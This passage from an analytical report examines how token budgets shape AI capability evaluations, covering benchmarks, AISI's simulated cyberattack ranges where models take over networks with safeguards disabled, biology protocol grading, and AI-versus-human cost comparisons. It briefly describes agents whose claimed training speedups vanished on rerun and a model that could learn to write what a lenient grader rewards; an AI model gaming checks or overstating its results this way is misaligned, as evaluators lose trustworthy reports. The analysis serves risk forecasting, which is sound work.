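Using a third fewer tokens moves a curve only a short way along a logarithmic axis. If TerminalBench scores rose by 25 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, a 33% saving would add about four points at a fixed budget. Reach on that benchmark actually rose by 25 points. The saving was slightly larger, at 39%, on the 50 TerminalBench tasks that all six models could solve, so it isn't an artefact of newer models taking on harder tasks.

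Using fewer tokens doesn't always lower the cost either. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares commercial models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens on coding tasks as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, so the cost was about the same. Astra scored two points higher.

A forecaster who has only an older model's curve can allow for better efficiency by shifting the curve to the left. Better reliability is harder to estimate, but it involves tasks that already contribute to the older model's score. New reach can't be estimated from the curve, because tasks that the older model has no chance of solving add nothing to its score at any budget. The curve therefore flattens out below 100%, and its shape doesn't show how many of the remaining tasks the next model will solve. On FrontierMath,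 the curves of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. Ruiloba Portilla also found a plateau in every release period examined.

Since then, FrontierMath scores have risen much further. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the benchmark's hardest tier in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model. These tests didn't use matched budgets, so they don't show how much of the increase came from better models and how much from greater spending.

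Ten attempts are too few to establish a boundary as sharp as the word "reach" suggests. If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least twice in ten, so the task will almost certainly count as out of reach. Some of the tasks that newer models "unlocked" may therefore have been available from older models to someone willing to pay for hundreds of attempts, but nobody ran enough attempts to find out how many such tasks there were.

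Progress was also less even than the averages suggest. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. This matters if a dangerous capability depends on one particular task.

### Retries, and who checks the answers

Each curve in the paper plots the score of the best answer a model has submitted so far, so it can't fall as spending rises, even if the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In effect, the curve measures coverage within a single attempt.

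McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first answer or only the last. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then moved away from it. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution once they had one. A small pilot suggested that using a language model to choose among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

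Compared with the first answer alone, retries added between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam depended on feedback. Retries added 25 points when the software revealed whether each answer was right, and 9 when it didn't. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where retries added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

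Software users can often get such feedback by running the program, but people with hard academic questions rarely have a way to get it, so the exam's curve with feedback overstates performance in real use.

The gains from retrying could also have come from a careless grader accepting wrong answers, but the paper rules this out fairly convincingly for the exam. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, was an older and cheaper model, but in a comparison with two stronger models it accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

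### One long attempt or ten short ones

To compare serial and parallel scaling, McFadyen and colleagues gave one attempt the whole budget or split the same budget equally among ten. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting gave a higher average score on all five benchmarks, by 28 points on HealthBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 6 on TerminalBench, and 3 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

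With smaller budgets, one long attempt was often better than ten shorter ones. Ten attempts overtook it at a total of about 219,000 tokens on the exam, somewhere between 5 and 10 million on TerminalBench, and above 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. A model that has to explore a large body of code needs a certain number of tokens before it can make progress, and a tenth of a modest budget may not be enough.

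Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts than with one. A tester who uses many short runs to save money may therefore underrate the newest models in particular.

The largest gains from parallel attempts are probably overstated, because the comparison equalizes the token budget but not the number of tokens used. On HealthBench without feedback, every attempt ended because the model was repeating itself, before it ran out of tokens. A single attempt with 10 million tokens available may stop after using a small fraction of them, while ten attempts sharing that budget get ten fresh starts. Splitting the budget then helps partly because it uses more tokens.

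HealthBench's grader is also noisy, which is another reason the 28-point gain is probably too high. The differences between its scores and the consensus of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24, when a reply needed only 0.38 to count as a success. Because one success in ten attempts is enough, an overestimate can turn a failure into a success, while an underestimate often makes no difference. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in the two directions cancel out, which would be true of an average but not of this measure.

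### Plateaus that come from the test

Repetition also explains many of the flat stretches in the curves. Without feedback, repetition ended 92% to 100% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where 34% of attempts used up their tokens. On the other four benchmarks, a larger token budget alone would have changed little, because the models had mostly stopped producing new answers. A different prompt or better tools might have kept them going, so these plateaus depend on both the model and the test.

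If a tester raises the token budget on TerminalBench tenfold but keeps a 15-minute limit, the score will stop rising at the number of tokens the model can use in 15 minutes. A limit on turns has the same effect. On FrontierMath, the program a model submits has 30 seconds to produce its answer, so a correct method that runs too slowly will fail at any token budget.

### More effort for less money on ARC-AGI-3

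A model's reasoning-effort settings can't stand in for a budget sweep, because higher effort sometimes costs less, as it did when ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The table gives the score and the total cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
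|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compact long conversations. On games that Astra solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, presumably because it didn't have to repeat earlier reasoning.

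With the Standard harness, each step above medium effort raised the score and cut the cost, although low effort scored worse than none. With the Provider Adapter, the scores hardly varied, but the cost fell at every step.

The Standard scores mostly fall as cost rises, but a forecaster needs the best score available at or below each cost. In the Standard column, only maximum effort meets that test, because it is both the cheapest setting and the highest-scoring. That leaves a single point, which isn't enough to estimate a slope. To learn what Astra could do for $5,000, a tester would have to stop runs at smaller budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues did.

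ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies under identical conditions. For risk forecasting, the Provider Adapter seems more relevant, since it is closer to what a capable user could set up. OpenAI quoted the 99.9% figure in its announcement.

### MirrorCode and runs of a billion tokens

Even 30 million tokens is a small budget for work that takes a person weeks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR and released in June 2026, tests whether a model can write complete copies of 25 existing programs without seeing the original source code. The model can run the original program on any input, read its documentation and test its own version as often as it likes against a visible set of examples. A real programmer with the old program at hand would also have this kind of feedback, unlike the answer key for an exam. For a task to count as solved, the copy must produce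 exactly the right output on every test, including hidden ones, which make up about a third of the total.

The original experiments allowed a billion tokens per attempt for all but the largest programs. AISI notes that a recent model used up to that many tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Its copy failed one of 2,001 tests, so the result was a near miss. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, and under that cap the gotree run would have been recorded as a clear failure.

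Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks overall, and the leading models of a year earlier would have managed about 30%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper as finding at least one perfect run for 17 of the 25 programs. The 17 include pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the tasks classed as large. This seems to conflict with the pkl result unless pkl is classed as medium.

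Costs rose between some model generations and fell between others. The Decoder reports that, on the same tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. This fits the uneven efficiency gains on the smaller benchmarks.

MirrorCode isn't a budget sweep, so its headline scores don't show how much of the improvement came from newer models and how much from the generous budget. Its limits have also changed since the original experiments, and Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days per attempt. One of the original runs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, so the seven-day limit would have stopped it long before it finished.

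The original programs are open source, so models have probably seen some of the code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though it may have helped. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter objected that most of these programs are collections of small, standard functions. That would make them unusually well suited to long serial runs, because a model can write and check each function before starting the next. A billion tokens may help much less with work that lacks an exact specification or a working original to compare against.

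## Controlled budget sweeps on cyberattack tasks and the gap in biology

Among the dangerous abilities that governments test for, hacking is probably the easiest to draw a capability curve for, because a computer can check the result. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text (the flag). The test software compares this text with the right answer. If the model fails, the tester can reset the system and let it try again. Real attackers can also usually tell when they have broken into a system, so the objection to curves that rely on an answer key is weaker here.

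### Narrow tasks with up to 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on parallel experiments by AISI and Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used a form of context compaction. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

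Success in AISI's runs rose roughly with the logarithm of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A line through those two results rises by about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, or a little over 5 per doubling. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would report that this model almost always fails.

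The experiments had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and AISI couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. Irregular's results point in the same direction, but they can't confirm the slope because the number of tokens per turn can vary widely. The 8% may also be only about six tasks, if the set was about as large as the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' later paper.

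That paper covers ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five attempts at each task and the same limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues applied the one-point rule described earlier and found that all ten curves were still rising at the limit. Every score, including those of the oldest models, is therefore a lower bound.

Using fewer tokens contributed more to newer models' progress on these tasks than on the general benchmarks, but most of the progress still came from solving tasks that the older models could not. For a task of average difficulty, the regression gives an estimated gain of 49 points in reach and 22 in reliability from the oldest model to the newest, with the largest gains on harder tasks. Output tokens per solved task fell by about 75%, the largest reduction on any benchmark in the study. If total tokens fell by as much, the curve would move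 left by 0.6 of a tenfold step, which would add about 11 points at a fixed budget, assuming AISI's illustrative slope.

Budgets also complicate comparisons over time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI tested models on those tasks with 50 million tokens, and its chart of the results includes only models released since August 2025. Its chart for easier tasks goes back to 2022 and uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens. If earlier models also had the smaller limit on the expert tasks, part of the rise from zero to 73% came from the larger token limit.

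### When to give up and start again

A larger budget raises the success rate, but it also lets failing attempts run for longer. Irregular suggests tracking the total cost per success at each budget. On subsets of difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular both found that this cost fell and then rose as the budget grew. It is high at small budgets because hardly any attempts succeed, and at very large budgets because the extra money goes mainly to attempts that have already made a fatal mistake or are stuck on something the model can't solve.

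The logarithmic rule gives a rough idea of where the lowest point lies. Suppose the success rate is S(x) = a + b·log₁₀(x) and every attempt uses its whole budget x. The tokens needed per success are then x/S(x), which is lowest when

S = b / ln(10) ≈ 0.43·b

With b at 18 points, the cheapest place to stop is where only about 8% of attempts succeed. AISI's illustrative model would give these figures:

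| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

The last figure is somewhat too high because successful attempts stop early, but the correction can't be more than 30%. An attacker who would settle for any of many targets should therefore make short attempts and move on. But if the attacker needs to get into one particular system, short attempts might never succeed, however many are made, and the success rate in the table averages such targets with easy ones. A tester who picks the budget with the lowest cost per success will get a good estimate of what typical successes cost, but will miss capabilities that only appear in long runs.

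### The Last Ones

Breaking into a company's network takes dozens of steps across many machines. Narrow tasks don't test whether a model can connect those steps, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small corporate network. Testers call this kind of simulated network a cyber range. The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

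Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. According to AISI, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps with the same token budget, so the improvement didn't come only from using more tokens. Mythos Preview's average was still rising at 100 million tokens.

Weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that it finished 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by this much or more about a quarter of the time, so the improvement may be luck. The curves show a clearer difference over a longer period. The curve for GPT-4o, from 2024, flattened early, while the curves for the newest models climbed steeply past a million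 tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues drew curves for five models on this range, using data that AISI had collected earlier, partly for a study by Folkerts and colleagues (2026). They cite that study for the finding that differences between leading models often become clearer at large budgets. Three of the five curves were still rising at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently at the limit of its ability. The newer Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at an average close to the top of the scale, where it had little room to improve. Recording only whether each model had reached a plateau would miss this difference.

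The curves above 10 million tokens are also based on fewer runs. Sonnet 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to that point and 5 beyond it. A bend near 10 million could therefore come from the change in sample.

A forecaster should also read the vertical axis carefully, because it shows the average number of steps. If three attempts by the first Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps and the overall average was 22, the other seven averaged about 18. For someone worried about a complete takeover, the share of attempts that finish matters much more than the average, and it can change quickly. Suppose all steps are equally hard and a run ends at the first one it fails. Raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% then doubles the share of attempts that finish, from 30% to 60%.

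AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version completed both ranges.

### Zero Energy, and whether GPT-5.6 Sol gave any warning

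The Last Ones contains a weak route that AISI planted for models to find. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no such route and much stronger security. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

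AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards on all three models, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of 78%. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

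*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median solve as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the fastest single run, which cost $50. Neither Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) nor EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) mentions a token budget, and dollars can't be converted into tokens without the price of each kind of token used. Both models always succeeded, so their spending can still be compared at a fixed score. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 40% of the money and 36% of the time that GPT-6 Astra did.

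Sol's failures on Zero Energy gave little warning of this. If a model never succeeds, its success curve is flat at zero, whether it needed twice the budget or had no chance at all. Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Twelve failures in a row, for example, would be compatible with a success rate as high as 22%. A count of the intermediate steps Sol completed at each budget would be more informative than the final result.

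The trend leading up to Sol was no more alarming. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the most severe flaws that Sol found were ones GPT-5.5 had also found, and its cost per success was similar or slightly higher. Anyone extrapolating from those two models would have predicted slow progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then compared Sol with its successor:

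| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real products, "easy" | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, "medium" | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, "hard" | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, "elite" | 0% | 0% |

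Sol already succeeded at most of the single tasks in network attack and in finding flaws, but at only about a quarter of the long scenarios. When a model has most of the separate skills, a small gain in reliability can be enough to make long attacks work, as the arithmetic for The Last Ones shows. A forecaster who compared the two kinds of test could reasonably have expected a jump in success on the long scenarios, though probably not when it would happen. The difficulty labels on the real products would have helped less, because Sol did slightly better on the products Irregular had predicted would be "hard" than on those it had predicted would be "easy".

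OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, Astra succeeded far more often than Sol and used far fewer output tokens. Irregular assumed the same price per token for both models and found that Astra's successful runs cost much less than Sol's. On these tests, Astra's curve would be higher than Sol's and further to the left. Extending Sol's curve to larger budgets could show what Sol would achieve with more spending, but it couldn't predict a shift like this.

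### Defenders, noise and the cost of being caught

None of these results shows whether a model could avoid detection. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team monitoring the network and responding. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research institute RAND, argues that tests need to include active defenders as well as passive targets.

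A defender could change the shape of the curve as well as its height. Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and each failure carries a probability d that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is

p / [p + d(1 − p)]

This has the same form as the formula for a checker that accepts some wrong answers. With d = 5%, an attacker who succeeds on 10% of attempts gets in 69% of the time, and one who succeeds on 1% gets in 17% of the time. In a test without defenders, both would approach 100% with enough attempts. The defended curve levels off after some tens of attempts, and further spending doesn't raise it. Failed attempts have little consequence in a laboratory, so the undefended curve overstates what retries would achieve against a live network.

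Nobody can determine the right value of d from the existing runs. The models had no reason to avoid detection in The Last Ones, so counting the alerts they triggered would probably overstate how many they would trigger if they needed to stay hidden. Irregular's evasion tasks come closest to measuring the ability to avoid detection, and they are the only category of single tasks in which Astra barely improved on Sol. This is some reason to expect slower progress against defended networks, although the evasion tasks are only part of a set of 22.

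Detection matters much less when an attacker is looking for new flaws in software, because the attacker can work on a private copy and use the result later. In this respect, Irregular's tests on real products are closer to a real attack than a simulated network is. In those tests, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software but had no success against what Irregular calls fully hardened targets. News reports also describe Zero Energy as a hardened network, so "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of difficulty.

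Zero Energy is also smaller than most real corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which leaves an attacker fewer ways in but less to search through. The models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold. The next version will test attacks from outside and from inside separately. The current result is better evidence that the models can take over a network once inside than that they can get in.

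Real conditions can also favour the attacker. RAND observed one model using another model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money. A budget sweep with independent attempts can't capture this because each attempt starts from the same place. AISI describes the Zero Energy results as a floor on what the models can do, so the models may be more capable than the results show, even without better tools or human help.

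### Biology and chemistry

In its March post, AISI called it an open question whether these gains from longer runs extend beyond hacking. None of the seven benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' study tests dangerous biology or chemistry, and the flat curve for medical conversations on HealthBench is a poor substitute. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, has extensive results in both fields. But it plots performance in knowledge, DNA design and writing laboratory instructions against release date rather than spending, so its charts show that models have improved but not how much of any score depends on the budget.

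The results are serious enough that the missing data on inference cost matters. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models beat the biology baseline by up to 60%. Models also began to write feasible protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) in late 2024.

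A tester could easily run the questions at ten different token budgets, but the resulting curve might be a poor measure of risk. Answering the questions involves no experiments, so a model that lacks a fact can't discover it by trial and error. It can reason for longer or produce more answers, but extra answers soon stop helping without a reliable way to choose among them. The curve could therefore level off early, even if the same model would be much more useful to someone who could test its suggestions.

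Protocols have a different problem, which is that the grader can pass bad ones. AISI uses language models to score each protocol from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It then confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols were feasible. This is a sensible way to compare single protocols, but a large budget gives the model many more chances to get a bad one passed. Suppose one in 50 of the model's protocols is workable, and the grader passes every workable one and 5% of the rest. If the model keeps writing until a protocol passes, that protocol has only a 29% chance of working, however large the budget. The measured success rate would still climb towards 100% as the budget grew. With feedback from the grader, the model could also learn to write what the grader rewards, which would raise the measured rate without making the protocols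 any better.

Checking every attempt in a laboratory would solve this, but experiments are slow and expensive. If one trial costs $1,000 and takes three weeks, while the model's advice costs $1, spending ten times as much on the model raises the total cost by less than 1%. Ten trials in a row would take 30 weeks. Better advice that cut the number of trials to five would save about $5,000 and 15 weeks, but a tester plotting results against tokens couldn't see that saving without running the trials. For laboratory work, the number of trials is probably a more useful horizontal axis than tokens.

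The most direct evidence about misuse comes from studies of people using the models. AISI found that non-experts who used leading models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). To plot capability against token budget this way, researchers would need a new group of participants for each budget, because people learn from doing the task once. Participants' time and skill might also limit the results long before the token budget did.

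A budget sweep looks more practical for biological work done entirely on a computer. AISI tests whether models with search and analysis tools can design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. The output is a text file, so software can check at least whether the model retrieved the right sequences and put them in the right order. In AISI's tests, models could find sequences from high-level instructions but struggled to complete a whole design. For example, they joined the parts in the wrong order. Larger budgets helped models overcome similar failures in hacking tasks, which also have several steps and a checkable result. A sweep could test whether larger budgets help here too, though someone with a correct file would still have to do the laboratory work.

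## Comparing AI spending with what a human would cost

GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy cost $168. That would be expensive if a human expert could do the job in an hour, and very cheap if the expert needed a month. The dollar figure shows whether a given actor can afford to use the model, but judging whether anyone would choose it over a person requires comparing that figure with the cost of hiring the person.

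*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compares the cost of an AI agent with a professional's pay for penetration testing, in which companies pay people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. One version of the agent, ARTEMIS, cost $944, or $59 an hour, while a penetration tester earns about $60 an hour ($125,034 a year). Another version found about as many weaknesses as the first for roughly a quarter of the cost. The comparison with human pay is rough because an hour of the agent's work may not be worth an hour of a professional's, and ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the humans did.

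### Two measures and an experiment

To compare an agent's curve s_A(x) with a person's, METR adds s_H(x), a human's score after spending x. The human-relative cost of reaching a target score s̄ is then

s_H⁻¹(s̄) / s_A⁻¹(s̄)

A ratio of 10 means the human costs ten times as much as the agent. The ratio can still be used when agents beat humans at every budget, but it usually changes with the target.

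The second measure is the expenditure horizon, the highest spending level at which the agent still matches or beats a human given the same money:

sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

This measure suits agents that outperform humans early, then slow down while humans keep improving. METR compares such an agent to a fruit picker who can reach only the low apples. Running the agent twice doesn't double the harvest, because the first run takes most of the apples within reach. A sensible buyer would switch to humans before the horizon, as soon as the next dollar would achieve more if spent on human work.

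If the agent wins at every budget, it has no finite horizon. METR (2026) notes that if this became true across all of frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions, including those in several companies' safety policies. Risk forecasters therefore have reason to track how the horizon grows.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR's agents started from the 78th record, set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds.

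To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours and saved 9.8% in total. It also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled those estimates up to match what the contributors had reported. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That figure is probably too low, because one contributor had spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, which is more than the average of 24 hours reported for the six records in the sample.

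Six models then worked alone for up to five days each, with 32 chips and up to $10,000. In most runs, 70–90% of the money went to experiments and the rest to tokens. METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times, and all the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that keeps the best of many measurements will seem to improve as it spends more, even if its code is no faster.

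The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest and made training about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain came from changes worth accepting. If only those changes counted, its horizon would be at most about $2,250.

The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress. The speedups in brackets are the horizon divided by that price:

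| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.3%) | $2,300 (0.9%) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.4%) | $9,400 (0.9%) |

METR argues that the speedup at the crossing point should be steadier than the horizon itself. This holds between the two higher prices, but between $1,000 and $2,500, Opus 4.8's speedup rises about 11-fold and its horizon 27-fold, and the two models swap rank. The $14,400 figure is more than the run was allowed to spend, so it presumably rests on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing further.

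METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000, so these agents had contributed little by comparison. The Decoder pointed out that the test did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The result is most useful as a baseline for later models.

Programming contests provide similar evidence, measured in time instead of money. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems. They rated the solutions with Elo, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If all attempts are equally good on average, the best of n attempts beats the best of m others with probability n/(n + m). Repeated independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Most agents beat this rate at first, but all fell below it by the largest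 budgets.

Unlike the agents, the best human contestants gained more from each later doubling of their time. In the one contest where Liu and colleagues compared both over the same hours, the agents' scores leveled off and the top ten humans overtook them within days. The comparison probably favors the humans, because the top ten were chosen by their final results, and improving late is one way to finish well. When the humans overtake the agents also depends on how the agents use their budget. On one puzzle, three separate sessions beat a single long one by 264 points, enough to win about 82% of comparisons.

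### Longer tasks need more tokens

A human's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task. AISI found that an agent's does something similar. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, it plotted the fewest tokens that any agent had used to succeed against the time a skilled human would need. The points roughly follow a power law:

tokens ≈ c · t^α

where t is human time, c is a constant, and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. With α at 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens, and the cost relative to a human stays constant. With α at 0.7, it needs only five times the tokens, so the relative cost halves.

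There are reasons to doubt that α is quite this low. The chart includes only tasks that some agent solved, so it leaves out long tasks that needed more tokens than the testers allowed, which makes the line look flatter. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so even an α of 1 would imply only 2,400 times as many tokens for a week as for a minute, whereas the rule of thumb implies at least 100,000 times as many. The rule of thumb may describe typical runs and the power law only the ones that used the fewest tokens, but the two would give a tester very different budgets for week-long tasks.

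The relationship is also too loose to predict the cost of a single task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems that experts had sorted by difficulty. The rank correlation between difficulty and token use was only 0.32 (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Token use also varied between runs of the same model on the same problem, by a factor of about two on average and up to 30 in the most extreme cases.

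These results are compatible with AISI's. Nearly all the tasks that Bai and colleagues studied take a person less than four hours, and a trend that is clear across tasks of one minute to 20 hours can easily disappear in such a narrow range. Bai and colleagues also averaged over all runs, including failures, whereas AISI used the cheapest successful run. In their data, the most expensive runs were no more accurate than moderately priced ones and involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, so a long run may be a sign that the model is stuck.

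The power law matters to forecasters mainly because a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 20-hour simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who knows the fewest tokens needed to succeed at one-hour tasks should allow at least 13 to 40 times as many for a 40-hour task, and more to leave room for mistakes.

A fixed budget can also make progress look slower than it is. AISI found that, among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons on hacking tasks was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. As models become able to do longer tasks, more of those tasks require more tokens than the smaller budget allows.

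Task length grew more slowly than the token budget. With a budget 20 times larger, AISI's estimate of the task length the best current models can handle rose from about 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven. If tokens were the only constraint, it would have risen by a factor of at least 20. Many of the longer tasks were presumably too hard for the models even with more tokens.

### Was recent progress bought with unsustainable spending?

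If agents can do longer tasks only by spending ever closer to what a human would cost, the trend in time horizons will soon extend to tasks that no one would pay agents to do. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* argued in December 2025 that this was already happening. He divided the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the hours a human would need to do it. On this measure, a human software engineer cost $120 an hour.

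At their most economical, the models cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3). Hourly costs rose steeply as each model neared its plateau, reaching $13 for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending accounted for part of the trend.

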